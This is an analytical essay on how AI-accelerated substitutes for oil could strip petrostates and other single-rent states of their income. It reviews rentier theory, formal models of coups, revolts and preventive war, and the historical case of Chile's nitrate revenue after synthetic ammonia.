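# Rapid AI-driven economic disruption and the political stability of states that depend on a single source of income

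## States that live on one source of income, and what AI could do to it

Some governments pay their soldiers, officials and citizens mainly from one source of income, usually oil or gas exports. Scholars have studied such states since the 1970s, mostly to explain why so few are democracies. *Resource Concentration and Authoritarianism* (Stanford's Europe Center, 2026) reports that the political scientist Lucan Way counts about 90 percent of oil states as authoritarian between 2000 and 2021.

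Artificial intelligence (AI) could speed up technological change enough to destroy the single source of income that holds such a state together, perhaps while its present rulers are still in office. The state might then reform and learn to live on taxes. It might also suffer a military coup, slide into civil war, attack a neighbour, or carry on poorer than before.

### Rent and the rentier state

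Rent is income above the cost of production, earned by controlling something scarce, such as an oil field. If a barrel costs $10 to produce, including a normal return on capital, and sells for $70, the rent is $60. *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987) starts from Adam Smith's remark that high wages and profits cause high prices, while high rent is the effect of a high price. When the price of oil falls, the owner of the field still has to pay the drillers, so the loss comes out of the rent.

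The phrase "rentier state" is older than the oil boom. Economists in the early twentieth century used it for European states that lent money to other governments (Ross 2001, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*). Hossein Mahdavy, writing about Iran in 1970, gave it its present meaning of a state that receives substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. These rents usually come from oil, but a state can also collect rent on its location, as Egypt does from ships in the Suez Canal and as Jordan and Syria have done from pipelines.

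Beblawi tightened the definition in a volume he edited with the political economist Giacomo Luciani. In his version, rent dominates the economy and comes from abroad, only a few people produce it while the majority distribute or spend it, and the government is its main recipient. The foreign origin matters because rent from abroad can support a country that produces little else, whereas rent that citizens pay one another requires an economy that already produces something. By Beblawi's figures, no more than 2 to 3 percent of the workforce in the Arab oil states of the 1980s produced and distributed the oil wealth, which added 60 to 80 percent to gross domestic product (GDP).

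This definition does not require oil. *Rentier Wealth, Unruly Law, and the Rise of Opposition* (Okruhlik, 1999) describes earlier rentier states that lived on trade in gold or bat guano. Many mineral exporters also fit, since mines yield rent, employ few people and pay much of their surplus to the state. Most coffee and cotton exporters do not, because the crops yield little rent and the money goes to many private growers. *Rethinking the Rentier Curse* (Malik) proposes widening the idea to cover foreign aid, the money that migrants send home, and the profits that governments create by manipulating markets. Migrants' money fits poorly, though, because it goes to families before any of it reaches the government. A single-rent state is a rentier state in which one rent supplies most of the government's revenue, and a petrostate is a single-rent state whose rent comes from oil or gas.

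How a state distributes its income matters as much as where the income comes from. In the early 1950s the ruler of Kuwait began buying land from prominent families at prices that had little to do with market value, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates later did the same. Gulf governments also became the employer of last resort for nearly every citizen who wanted a government job. Their laws required foreign firms to sell through local agents, so citizens could earn money from their citizenship. Beblawi describes the result as layers of rentiers with the state at the top. Much of this is patronage, meaning jobs, contracts and payments given in return for political support. The most important recipients are the ruling coalition, which consists of the officers, party chiefs and other people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power. A fall in oil revenue therefore also affects shopkeepers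 and landlords who work outside the oil industry.

Okruhlik objects that accounts like this leave out politics. Rulers decide how to spend rent, and in Saudi Arabia the ruling family's choices created opponents. When revenue fell in the mid-1980s, the government left workers unpaid and contracts unfulfilled but kept funding its Islamic universities, which became the nucleus of early opposition to the family. Business families and civil servants from the ruling family's home region, two groups that had grown with the oil boom, joined forces against the family's attempts to restructure the economy. On this view, predicting what happens to a government requires knowing whom the ruler decides to stop paying as well as how much income is lost.

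### Which states qualify, and how dependent they are

Scholars have no agreed test for a petrostate. One common rule, among four listed in ClimaTalk's *Are We Leaving The Petrostate Model Behind?*, counts a country as a petrostate if its net oil exports exceed 10 percent of GDP. A country can cross that line simply because the oil price changes. Older statistical studies used other cut-offs. One excluded every country that earned more than half of its export income from fuel in 1984–86, and another set the threshold at two-thirds of exports plus about 1 percent of the world's oil trade. Ross calls such cut-offs arbitrary and says they imply that oil has no effect on politics until a country crosses them. His own table, mostly of 1995 figures, ranks states by fuel exports as a share of GDP. A 10 percent cut-off applied to that table would include both Norway, at 13 percent, and Kuwait, at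 46 percent.

The oil share of government revenue is the more telling number, and it is harder to get. Oil money arrives as royalties, taxes, signing bonuses and the profits of state companies. Governments can hide part of it, for instance by understating the value of fuel that they sell at home, as Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, points out. The figures that exist are of uneven age:

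- Arab oil states in the 1980s: more than 90 percent of budget revenue, in Beblawi's account.
- Kuwait in 2008: over 90 percent of government income, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2008).
- Iraq in 2026: more than 55 percent, by inference. An adviser to the prime minister said that the government hopes to raise the non-oil share to 45 percent within ten years, as reported in Al Bilad's *العراق يستهدف زيادة الإيرادات غير النفطية إلى 45%* (2026). The true share is probably well above that floor.

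Ross's table gives only the export measure for Saudi Arabia and Nigeria. Fuel exports were 34 percent of Saudi GDP in 1995 and 45 percent of Nigerian GDP in 1991. Russia is less extreme than any of these states because it has a large domestic economy to tax, but Way uses it as his main example of a state whose business class depends on the government's favour.

The Middle East and North Africa earned over $1 trillion from oil and gas in 2025 and supplied around 30 percent of the world's oil and gas exports, according to *The Twilight of Oil in an Age of Uncertainty* (Muasher 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment.

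### Four ways to lose the income

A government's income from a resource is the product of three things:

income = (price − cost) × volume × the state's share

Price and cost are per barrel, volume is the number of barrels sold, and the state's share is the part of the rent that reaches the treasury through taxes, royalties and ownership. When the price falls, high-cost producers lose a larger share of their rent. If oil drops by a quarter, from $80 to $60 a barrel, a country with costs of $20 a barrel loses one third of its rent, which falls from $60 to $40. A country with costs of $50 loses two thirds, as its rent falls from $30 to $10.

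A revenue shock is a large, quick fall in this income. The most familiar kind is a fall in price, which affects every exporter at once. It tends to correct itself, because cheap oil discourages drilling and encourages driving until the price recovers. Governments that have been through several such falls therefore have some reason to borrow and wait.

A blocked export route cuts volume but leaves the oil and its buyers in place. Iraq lost income this way in 2026, and the loss was unusually sudden and unusually fully reversed. The country had exported about 3.5 million barrels a day, mostly through the Strait of Hormuz, until Iran's blockade of the strait cut its oil exports by 90 percent. *Iraq lost over $40 billion in revenue during war, says official*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports an Iraqi official's estimate that the losses had reached $40–45 billion by July. Exports were still only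 around 200,000 barrels a day in May, but by November they were back at 3.6 million (Lee, 2026, *Iraq Oil Revenues hit $8.8bn in October*). By then Baghdad was preparing to ask OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, for a higher quota (Cabral, 2026, *Iraq's oil revenues hit $8.8bn*).

By contrast, when an oil field runs down, output shrinks and each barrel costs more to extract, usually over decades and on a timetable that the government's own geologists can estimate. The loss is permanent, but it falls on one country, and its neighbours may even gain.

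The remaining possibility is that buyers stop wanting the product because something better or cheaper has replaced it. Price and volume then fall together for every exporter, and no later scarcity brings them back. This is a permanent shock, meaning that people expect it to last, whereas a blockade is a temporary shock that they expect to reverse. If a state would otherwise earn the same rent every year indefinitely, and future income is discounted at 5 percent a year, losing all of the rent for one year costs the state just under 5 percent of the value of the whole stream, while losing half of the rent permanently costs it 50 percent. A bank has good reason to keep lending to a government through the smaller loss but very little reason to do so through the larger one, because the oil in the ground was the security for the loan.

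AI could bring about this loss of demand by speeding up research on substitutes such as batteries, solar cells and synthetic fuels. How soon this happens depends on the pace of AI research and on how quickly the world can build factories and replace cars and boilers once the designs exist. Muasher already expects demand to fall for environmental and geopolitical reasons, reducing the region's exports over the medium to long term. If that is right, AI would mostly make the decline happen sooner.

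AI could also lower the price of oil by making it cheaper to find and extract, and low-cost producers are more exposed to this than they seem. Leaving aside OPEC's output limits, the price settles near the cost of producing the most expensive barrel that buyers still need. If that barrel costs $70 and a Gulf field produces at $10, the Gulf state earns a rent of $60 a barrel. If AI tools then let the expensive producers drill at $40, the price drops to about $40 and the Gulf rent halves to about $30, although nothing has changed at the Gulf field. Higher sales at the lower price would make up some of the difference. Unlike an ordinary slump, the price drop would last because producers would keep using the new drilling methods.

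A foreseeable loss of income can also do damage before it happens. Once lenders and officers believe the income will be gone in ten years, lenders may refuse to refinance debts now, and officers may doubt the ruler's promises of future pay.

### What "instability" covers

Writers on oil and politics often use "instability" for several events with different causes. In a protest, citizens make demands, and the government may well survive. In a coup, insiders, usually soldiers, seize power. A change of leader can come through a coup, an election or the leader's death in office, and it may change nothing else. Regime change replaces both the rules by which a state is governed and the group that governs it. Civil war is sustained fighting between the government and an organised armed opponent inside the country, while foreign war is fighting against another state.

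Mixing these outcomes can hide the effects that researchers are looking for. Ross concludes in a review of the field that oil wealth makes authoritarian regimes more durable and also helps trigger violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries. A researcher who combined both in a single index of instability might find that oil has no effect. Ross also separates studies of how long rulers last from studies of how long regimes last, since a ruling family or party can remove its leader to stay in power. Losing oil income might therefore make a coup more likely and a separatist war less likely in the same country, for example where rebels had been fighting over the oil fields.

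### Dependence and rent per head

Oil wealth can be measured as dependence, which is the share of revenue, exports or GDP that comes from oil, or as rent per head, which is oil income divided by population. In Ross's 2001 table, Kuwait and Nigeria are almost equally dependent, at 46 and 45 percent of GDP, but Nigeria has to spread its oil income over many times more people. Its government therefore cannot come close to offering most citizens a salary, as Kuwait's can.

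Dependence is partly a measure of poverty. A poor country burns little of its own fuel, so it exports more of it, and it has few other industries, so oil makes up a larger share of its economy. The United States, in Ross's example, produces more oil per head than Nigeria but depends on it less. A statistical link between oil dependence and war may therefore show only that poor countries have more wars. *Oil and the new wars* reports tests in which neither resource rents as a share of GDP nor resource rents per head helped to predict later values of the other.

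Basedau and Lay's *Resource curse or rentier peace?* (2009) examines both oil dependence and oil wealth per head. Across countries, civil wars were more likely to begin at low and high levels of oil dependence than at levels in between, while high oil wealth per head tended to go with less violence. Among the most dependent exporters, the rich ones kept the peace through heavy spending on the population and security forces, and through protection from foreign powers.

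If a rich petrostate that gets 90 percent of its revenue from oil loses half of that oil income, its rent per head falls by half, but its dependence falls only to about 82 percent. It then resembles the poorer, highly dependent exporters among which Basedau and Lay found more violence. Its foreign protection may also weaken if the protectors came for the oil. This inference is tentative because the study compares different countries rather than following one through a collapse. A newly poor state still has its roads, its schools and perhaps a large sovereign fund. Unlike a state that was always poor, it also has a population used to being paid.

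Hardly anyone has studied what AI would do to states that depend on one source of income, so an answer has to draw on research done for other purposes, none of which matches the case exactly. Studies of oil prices cover many countries and decades, but people expected most of the price falls to reverse. The Hormuz blockade was fast enough to compare, but it ended within the year. When fields run out, the income is lost for good, though their owners have decades of warning. The closest parallels are the few cases in which a new technology or a legal ban destroyed a state's main source of income.

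## What formal models predict when a ruler's income falls

Economists and political scientists have several models of rulers who run short of money. In most, the outcome depends on what the ruler or a challenger can credibly promise to pay next year.

### Low taxes, spending and repression

Rentier theory describes three ways in which oil income protects an authoritarian ruler. The government can tax citizens very little, which gives them less reason to demand a say over the budget. It can hand out jobs, subsidies and contracts. It can also hire many soldiers and police. *The New Rentierism in the Middle East* (Clarke 2025) treats low taxes and spending as a single mechanism and adds a slower one, in which oil countries grow rich without developing the educated middle class that scholars have long associated with democracy.

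These supports would probably weaken at different speeds. Spending suffers first because payrolls fall due every month. When the pandemic cut oil prices in 2020, Iraq's government had to borrow to pay salaries and pensions of at least $4.5 billion a month, according to *How cheap oil influences conflict dynamics*, a brief from the European Union's security research institute (EUISS). Replacing oil money with taxes takes much longer, since a tax office needs records, trained staff and people with incomes worth taxing. New taxpayers are also likely to ask for something in return. Repression can outlast the subsidies if the ruler pays the police before anyone else. But the political scientists Bueno de Mesquita and Smith point out that loyalists do this unpleasant work only if the ruler rewards them well. The lack of a middle class would persist for some time after the oil money had gone.

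Clarke questions how well spending bought citizens' consent even while the money lasted. Mass uprisings broke out in 2011 and 2019 in oil-rich Bahrain, Algeria, Libya and Iraq as well as in poorer Arab states. If he is right, a revenue shock would hit governments that had never fully secured that consent.

### Keeping a coalition together

Rentier theory explains little about which supporters a ruler must keep paying. Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and two co-authors addressed this question with selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone whose support could count in choosing a ruler. They call the ruling coalition the "winning coalition". In a direct presidential election, the selectorate is nearly every adult and the winning coalition is about half of them. In a military junta, both groups are small. A ruler with a small coalition does best by giving its members private rewards such as contracts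 and luxuries. A ruler who needs millions of supporters cannot afford private rewards for them all, so he or she provides public goods, which benefit everyone.

A small coalition tends to be loyal. A challenger can offer its members more money today than the ruler pays them, but once in power he may replace them with people he likes better. The ruler has already chosen the people he prefers, so current members can be fairly sure of their place. Defecting is riskier when there are more potential replacements.

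A simplified version with invented numbers shows roughly how large this advantage can be. Suppose a ruler receives 100 a year and needs ten supporters out of a hundred candidates. A challenger could spend the whole 100 immediately by giving ten defectors 10 each, but each defector would then have only a one in ten chance of a place in the new permanent coalition. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a payment of 1 a year starting next year is worth 20 today. If coalition members receive v a year, loyalty is worth 21v (v now and 20v for later years), while defection is worth 10 + 2v (10 now and a one in ten chance of 20v). These are equal when v is about 0.53, so the ruler can keep all ten supporters loyal with roughly 5 of the 100 and keep the rest.

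If the ruler's income now halves for good, the challenger's best offer halves too, and so does the payment that keeps supporters loyal. The ruler is poorer but no less secure. But if income stays at 100 this year and everyone knows that it will be zero from next year on, supporters have no future rewards to lose by defecting. The ruler must then match the challenger's full 10 a head, so the whole cushion disappears before oil income falls.

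On the same assumptions, a ruler with two years of income left needs to spend only about 14 of the 100, because supporters are waiting for the large final payout. The danger to the ruler therefore comes late and abruptly. In practice it would probably come earlier, since supporters would disagree about when the income would end. The calculation also leaves out public goods, which the full theory includes.

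Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* applies similar reasoning to a ruler's age. An autocrat who is old or ill has trouble promising future rewards because he may not be there to deliver them. Age therefore raises the risk of losing office for leaders with small coalitions but not for those with large ones. A healthy ruler with a failing oil industry is in a somewhat similar position. New rulers are also vulnerable because their supporters do not yet know who will keep a place in the coalition, so a revenue shock soon after a succession should be more dangerous than the same shock ten years later.

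The theory also covers revolts by people outside the coalition. Here the source of the government's money matters as much as the amount. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use the term "free resources" for income such as oil revenue and foreign aid, which needs little work from citizens. They use "coordination goods" for things like a free press and freedom of assembly, which help people organise a protest but also help them do business. A ruler who faces a threat of revolt can respond in either of two ways:

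- Provide more public goods, so that citizens have less reason to rebel.
- Restrict coordination goods, so that a rebellion is less likely to succeed.

In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith formally model a ruler's choice of whether to restrict coordination goods, which depends partly on where the government's revenue comes from. Restricting these goods hurts the economy and so reduces tax revenue, but a ruler who relies on oil loses almost nothing and can use the money to compensate the coalition for the freedoms it loses.

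In the model, losing oil income should therefore push a ruler towards liberalising, because censorship reduces the tax revenue that the ruler now needs. Once the ruler provides more public goods, the coalition still wants private rewards while everyone else wants public goods, and paying for both is expensive. Enlarging the coalition removes this conflict, since members of a larger coalition also want mainly public goods. The ruler and the old supporters might then accept a transition to democracy.

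This path requires an economy worth taxing. Comparing rulers who have free resources with rulers who do not also reveals little about the years in which a ruler has lost one source of income and has not yet built the other. In a later test by Smith (2023), institutions become more or less accountable depending on whether the masses or the elites pose the greater threat. When both threats are high, a leader has to guess which is worse, and institutions can move sharply in either direction. A petrostate that cut subsidies and officers' pay in the same year would be in that position.

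### Recessions and promises that nobody believes

In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, rulers can credibly promise future rewards, at least to their own supporters. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001), by contrast, the problem for rulers is that citizens know their promises will not last.

The model has two groups, a rich elite and a poor majority. While the elite rules, it sets taxes and the poor can threaten revolution. The economy is usually strong but occasionally falls into recession. A revolution destroys a fixed share of that year's income, so it costs less in a recession. If it succeeds, the poor permanently hold a share of the country's assets and the elite loses everything.

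In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite offers the poor money not to revolt during a recession. But the poor know the payments will stop once the economy recovers, because they will again have too much to lose from a revolution to threaten one. If they expect to gain enough from a revolt, even the largest payment the elite can make this year will not stop them. The elite then has to give up some control over future taxes by extending the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use the same logic to explain coups against democracies. The rich lose least from staging a coup during a recession, and the poor cannot commit to keeping taxes low afterwards.

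A permanent loss changes this argument in two ways. If every income in the model fell permanently by the same proportion, the cost and the gain of a revolution would shrink together, and the poor would have no more reason to revolt than in good times. The elite's promises would also become easier to believe. Acemoglu and Robinson find that frequent recessions make it easier to prevent a revolution without extending the vote, because the elite expects to face the threat again and so has reason to keep paying. A permanent slump would be the extreme case, although their model assumes that recessions are rare. On this reading, a lasting loss of income produces less pressure for democracy than a deep but temporary one, which is nearly the opposite of what selectorate theory suggests.

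The disagreement comes from what each model treats as the ruler's income. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite owns productive assets and taxes citizens' output, so a recession makes everyone poorer at once. A rentier government gets its money from foreigners. When that money stops, farmers and private shopkeepers may still earn something, and the government has to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson also exclude dictatorships that work against the interests of the rich, citing some socialist and African regimes. Many petrostates also fit the model awkwardly because much of their elite owes its wealth to the government.

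### Repression, civil war and a smaller prize

Neither of these models has much to say about armed conflict inside the country. Besley and Persson (2010), in *The Logic of Political Violence*, consider two groups of equal size, one in government and the other in opposition. Each can pay for an armed force to raise its chance of holding power next. The government finances its army from public funds, while the opposition has to draw fighters from its own members, who could otherwise earn a wage. Whoever wins decides how to spend the revenue. Three quantities determine how much violence follows:

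prize relative to wages = (government revenue − spending on public goods) ÷ wage

When this ratio is low, neither side arms and there is peace. Above a first threshold, the government arms alone, which Besley and Persson count as repression. Above a second threshold, the opposition arms too and there is civil war. The thresholds depend on political institutions. If the winner has to share revenue equally with the loser, neither side gains by fighting, so there is always peace.

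A fall in oil revenue should therefore make violence less likely, provided wages hold up. Suppose revenue is 100, public goods cost 20 and the wage is 10. The revenue left after paying for public goods is then 8 times the wage. If revenue falls to 60 and nothing else changes, the ratio drops to 4. In a rentier state, wages would usually fall too, because so many people work for the government or sell to those who do. If the wage fell to 4, the ratio would rise to 10 and violence would become more likely than before the shock. In this model, the effect of lost revenue on violence depends on whether ordinary people have work that does not depend on the state.

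Besley and Persson also assume that a government always finds it worthwhile to resist an insurgency, and they regard unresisted rebellions as rare. This assumption is reasonable for most countries in most years, but a government whose revenue has collapsed may be unable to pay an army at all, and the model excludes that case.

A fall in revenue leaves the ruler with less money to buy or suppress opponents, but it also makes the state worth less to anyone who captures it. EUISS argues that the first effect matters sooner. Payments to allies and security forces stop within months, whereas rebels who treat an oil field as an investment may hardly change their plans if they expect the price to recover. EUISS therefore expects cheap oil to destabilise exporters at first and calm them later. The later calm depends on exporters becoming less dependent on oil, and a country can stay poor for a long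 time before anything replaces its oil income.

A fall in people's own earnings can also make rebellion either more or less likely. In many models of civil war, the opportunity cost of joining a rebellion is the income a fighter gives up. *Estimating the Effect of Transitory Economic Shocks on Civil Conflict* (Ciccone, 2013) explains why the length of a shock matters. A bad harvest lowers what a farmer gives up by fighting this year but leaves the long-run value of controlling the country unchanged, so fighting becomes more attractive. A lasting decline lowers both, and the net effect could go either way. Ciccone credits this point to Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel. In *Economic Shocks and Civil War* (2009), they argue that low opportunity costs explain why wars start after income falls, but not why poor countries have more wars, because rebels in a country that has always been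 poor give up little by fighting but also gain little by winning.

Formal models also show how fear can make conflict more likely when income falls. In *Mutual fear and civil war* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel 2008), each side can mobilise to seize resources or to protect itself. When times are bad, each side knows that the other has less to lose by mobilising, and may strike first for that reason alone. This could matter in a petrostate with several armed services, where each can see that the others' pay is late.

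A model of war has to explain why the two sides fight instead of dividing the money, and none of these models does. Morgan and Reinhardt (2014), in *Commodity Price Volatility and Civil Conflict*, raise this objection to most research on commodities and civil war. When both sides can see that one has gained an advantage, the other should concede more, which can avert a war. By this argument, a weakened ruler would give rebels a ministry or a share of the budget.

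### Why a temporary loss can be the more dangerous one

The same distinction between the cost and the prize applies to coups. In a hypothetical state, oil rent is 100 a year and the officers receive 40 percent of it. If they join a challenger's coup, they lose this year's pay and have a 50 percent chance of getting all of next year's rent. If the coup fails, they get nothing.

| Case | Rent this year | Rent next year | Officers expect from loyalty | Officers expect from a coup |
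|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 100 | 100 | 40 + 40 = 80 | 50 |
| Temporary shock | 20 | 100 | 8 + 40 = 48 | 50 |
| Permanent shock | 20 | 20 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 10 |

The officers rebel only when the shock is temporary. Their pay has collapsed, so they give up little by rebelling now, and the challenger can still promise them the 100 that will arrive next year. After a permanent shock, the ruler is just as short of money this year, but the challenger has very little to offer.

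Small changes reverse this result. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith point out that promises may be broken, and if the officers expect to receive only 90 of the promised 100, the coup is worth 45 to them and they stay loyal. The ruler can also borrow 5 against next year's rent and give it to the officers, which makes loyalty slightly better than a coup. Temporary shocks are therefore most dangerous where a ruler cannot borrow and a challenger, perhaps a respected general, can make promises that officers trust.

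When the fall in income is permanent, savings can protect a ruler who spends them on the right people, but hoarding them gives others a reason to seize power. Suppose the state also has a fund of 50 that the ruler refuses to touch and that a successful coup would seize. The coup is then worth 35 to the officers, against 16 for loyalty, so they rebel even though the oil income has gone for good. If the ruler instead pays the officers 40 percent of the fund this year and spends the rest on other supporters, loyalty is worth 36 and the challenger again has only next year's 20 to offer.

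This suggests that a permanent loss of income caused by technology would lead to fewer coups to capture the oil money, but the ruler would still not be safe. The example assumes that officers stay in their jobs when their pay falls from 40 to 8. Many might go home or sell their services elsewhere, and a government can lose control of its territory this way without anyone trying to overthrow it. EUISS notes that patronage and repression are both costly and that a rentier state needs a high level of oil wealth to sustain them. Below that level, the ruler has to find another way to govern, such as bargaining with taxpayers or relying on a foreign patron.

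The officers also act on their beliefs about the future, which may be wrong. Early in a technological decline, a fall in oil revenue would look much like the price slumps that earlier governments survived. Officers who expected a recovery would behave as in the temporary case and might seize a state whose income never returned. Once everyone accepted that the income was ending, challengers would lose interest, but lenders would also become unwilling to lend. The models thus predict that most of the coup risk comes while people still disagree about whether the loss is permanent. They also predict a second danger near a known end date, when the ruler has no future rewards left to offer.

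### Declining power and preventive war

A ruler who is losing income at home might also fight abroad. War is destructive, so two states could normally both do better by agreeing in advance to the division a war would probably produce. The political scientist James Fearon proposed in 1995 that such agreements fail for three reasons: the states may have private information about their strength, they may be disputing something they cannot divide, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the agreement. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are also commitment problems. He shows that large, rapid shifts of power cause this commitment problem in several kinds of war, including preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later.

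In a two-period example, two states have 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year. If they go to war, the winner takes everything that remains and each side loses 20 to the fighting. One state is in decline and would win a war with probability 0.8 this year but only 0.2 next year.

If the declining state attacks now, it expects 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140. Its rival can hand over at most the full 100 this year to prevent the attack. The rival could promise more for next year, but by then a war would be worth only 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0 to the declining state, so the rival would have no reason to keep the promise. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 to the declining state, and it attacks even though war costs the two sides 40 in total.

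Now suppose that the declining state's chance of winning falls only to 0.7. Next year it could still expect 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50 from a war, so its rival would have to concede at least that much. Peace can then yield 150 in total, and the declining state has no reason to attack. In this example, it would attack only if its chance of winning were going to fall below 0.6. Powell explains that the stronger side must be offered at least as much as it could win by force, and a rival that is about to become much stronger cannot credibly promise that.

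The speed of decline therefore matters more than decline itself. An exporter whose income shrinks over forty years can keep renegotiating from a position only slightly weaker each time, while one that loses its income in five years might decide to attack before it becomes too weak to win. But what counts as fast depends on how much is at stake later. If next year stands for a longer future worth 300 instead of 100, even the milder decline leads to war, because an attack now is worth 0.8 × 400 − 20 = 300, while peace is worth at most 100 + 0.7 × 300 − 20 = 290.

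Technology that makes oil worthless also makes oil fields less worth fighting over. Suppose two states dispute a field that yields 100 this year and will yield only 20 next year because buyers are leaving. If one state expects its chance of winning a war to fall from 0.8 to 0.2, and war costs it 20, attacking now gets it 0.8 × 120 − 20 = 76, while a peaceful settlement could get it 100. The state can therefore do better by settling, even though it is rapidly losing power. The fall in the oil price would not weaken the incentive to attack in a dispute about a port, a border or the survival of a regime, because these would keep their value.

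The example depends on relative strength, so it also matters who else is losing income. A general fall in oil demand weakens every exporter at the same time, and the balance between two exporters with similar costs might change little. It would shift more between an exporter and a neighbour with a varied economy, or between a low-cost producer and a high-cost one, which loses a larger share of its rent when the price falls. Governments might also disagree about how soon the income will disappear, and so about who will be stronger in ten years. Private information of that sort is another of Fearon's reasons for war, and it can lead one side to offer too little.

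Powell describes two related mechanisms that may fit petrostates better than the basic example. In the first, a state may prefer a war that removes a threat to paying indefinitely for an army large enough to deter it, if the long-run cost of the army is higher than the expected cost of the war. An exporter that could easily afford its defence budget when oil was expensive may reach that point as its income falls, even if its rival's intentions have not changed. In the second, domestic factions whose relative power is shifting cannot commit to a division of the country's resources, and fighting can follow even though a unified state would have stayed at peace.

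A preventive war also has to achieve something lasting. Attacking a neighbour cannot restore foreign demand for oil, so the main cause of the attacker's decline would remain after a victory. The attacker could at most gain something that holds its value, such as territory or another source of revenue, which considerably narrows the set of plausible targets.

### Diversionary war, trade and the cost of fighting

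A ruler may have domestic reasons to fight even when war would not benefit the state. In a diversionary war, the ruler starts or escalates a conflict to rally support at home. A foreign enemy can make citizens more willing to accept hardship and make it easier for the government to treat its critics as traitors. A ruler who expects to lose office also has less to fear from defeat. If the ruler has a 10 percent chance of staying in power in peace and a 30 percent chance in war, he or she may choose a war that is bad for almost everyone else.

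The theory of diversionary war has some weaknesses when applied to petrostates. A wartime rally in public support might deter an uprising, but it does not pay the officers, and the selectorate model suggests that a ruler with a small coalition most needs to satisfy them. War also gives money, weapons and prestige to generals who might want the ruler's job. Foreign governments that notice the ruler's trouble may avoid giving any pretext for conflict. Diversionary conflict therefore seems more likely to involve threats or a limited clash than a full invasion, at least while the ruler can control how far it goes.

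The political scientist Dale Copeland's theory of trade expectations links war more directly to lost income. He argues that dependence on trade encourages peace as long as leaders expect the trade to continue. If they expect others to cut it off, dependence becomes a reason for war, because the state would lose its gains from trade and also bear the cost of adjusting. Suppose trade is worth 60 to a state and adjusting to its loss would cost 40. If leaders think trade has a 90 percent chance of continuing, the expected value of peace is 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 40 = 50. At 30 percent, it is −10, even if the current volume of trade is the same, so a war with a small positive payoff looks better.

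The theory fits cases where another government threatens an exporter's route or market, since force might reopen it. It fits less well when technology reduces demand. If buyers leave because batteries have become cheaper than petrol, the exporter has no blockade to break and no single government to blame. The theory might apply indirectly if the buyers also imposed tariffs or bans on oil, or if the exporter came to see control of some other resource as the only way to replace its income.

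The opposing argument is that poorer states fight less because they cannot afford to. Clarke says Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were able to intervene in neighbouring countries after 2011 because their enormous oil income paid for aid, weapons and modern armed forces. On that view, less oil money should mean fewer interventions. EUISS gives an example from Libya's civil war. The government in Tripoli depended on oil for almost 95 percent of its revenue, and in 2020 it lost most of that income to low prices and a blockade by its opponents. It had just gained a military advantage but could no longer pay its allied militias for a long campaign, and at the end of August its prime minister announced a halt to all military operations.

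Libya's government had little time and few other sources of money. A state with large reserves could fight for some years after its income began to fall, and its leaders would know that they could not afford to do so later. Reserves can thus make a government resemble the declining state in Powell's theory, which can fight now but has a shrinking chance of winning a later war. An exporter that expects to go bankrupt is therefore less restrained by the inability to pay for war than one that is already bankrupt.

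## Past cases in which a new technology or a ban destroyed a state's income

Formal models differ on whether a permanent loss of income endangers a ruler more than a temporary one. Few governments have faced a permanent loss. A chemical process cost Chile its nitrate revenue, a British law cost West African rulers their income from selling captives, and plantations in Asia cost two Brazilian states their rubber taxes. Chile kept the best records, and its case is the closest to that of a petrostate whose customers find a better alternative to oil.

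### Nitrate and the Chilean treasury

Farmers once used sodium nitrate, or saltpetre, as fertiliser, and arms makers turned it into explosives. The main natural deposits are in the Atacama Desert, in provinces that Chile took from Peru and Bolivia in the War of the Pacific (1879–83). In the 1890s Chile supplied almost four-fifths of the nitrogen the world used, according to 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America*.

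The treasury collected its share of the rent through an export tax, a fixed sum per tonne whatever the price. From the late 1890s the tax was about £2.50 a tonne. Peres-Cajías, Torregrosa-Hetland and Ducoing (2020), in *Resource abundance and public finances in five peripheral economies, 1850-1939*, put natural resources at less than 10 percent of Chilean government revenue in the mid-nineteenth century and more than 50 percent in most years from 1880 to 1930. Their figures include copper, but most of the money came from nitrate.

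Chile depended on nitrate even though it was able to collect other taxes. During the War of the Pacific, it introduced new direct taxes and collected them successfully. According to *The politics of direct taxation in Chile, 1870s-1890s*, the central government had abolished all its direct taxes or handed them to local authorities by the mid-1890s, because a dominant part of the elite had decided to stop paying. Governments began adding domestic taxes again in the early twentieth century, including a general income tax in 1924. Sabaté and Peres-Cajías (2025), in *The War of the Pacific and Chilean public revenues*, judge that these later taxes helped the state in the long run but did not remove its short-term exposure to the nitrate market.

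The German chemist Fritz Haber made ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air in 1909, and BASF opened the first commercial plant in 1913. A year later the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate. German factories could by then turn ammonia into nitric acid for explosives, and Bastias Saavedra repeats a common judgement that Germany would otherwise have run short of munitions and lost the war by 1915. After a few bad months in 1914, Chile's nitrate industry boomed because the Allies needed nitrate for their own shells, and exports reached nearly 3 million tonnes a year. Chile's nitrate income was therefore close to its peak while Germany was building the plants that would end it.

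Nitrate exports fell by more than two thirds in 1919, recovered, and slumped again in 1921–22 and in 1926. Producers had long responded to weak demand by jointly cutting output to hold up the price, and *Nitrate Industry* notes that this generally worked before the war. It worked much less well against synthetic plants, because a high nitrate price let the makers of the substitute charge more too. The Guggenheims, an American mining family, slowed the decline by introducing a cheaper way to refine low-grade ore.

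In 1928 and 1929 Chile again exported nearly 3 million tonnes of nitrate a year. But farmers around the world were using more fertiliser, and Chile's share of the world's nitrogen had dropped from over half in 1913 to roughly a quarter. This decline was easy to overlook because the treasury collected a fixed tax per tonne, so its revenue depended on the amount exported and not on the falling price.

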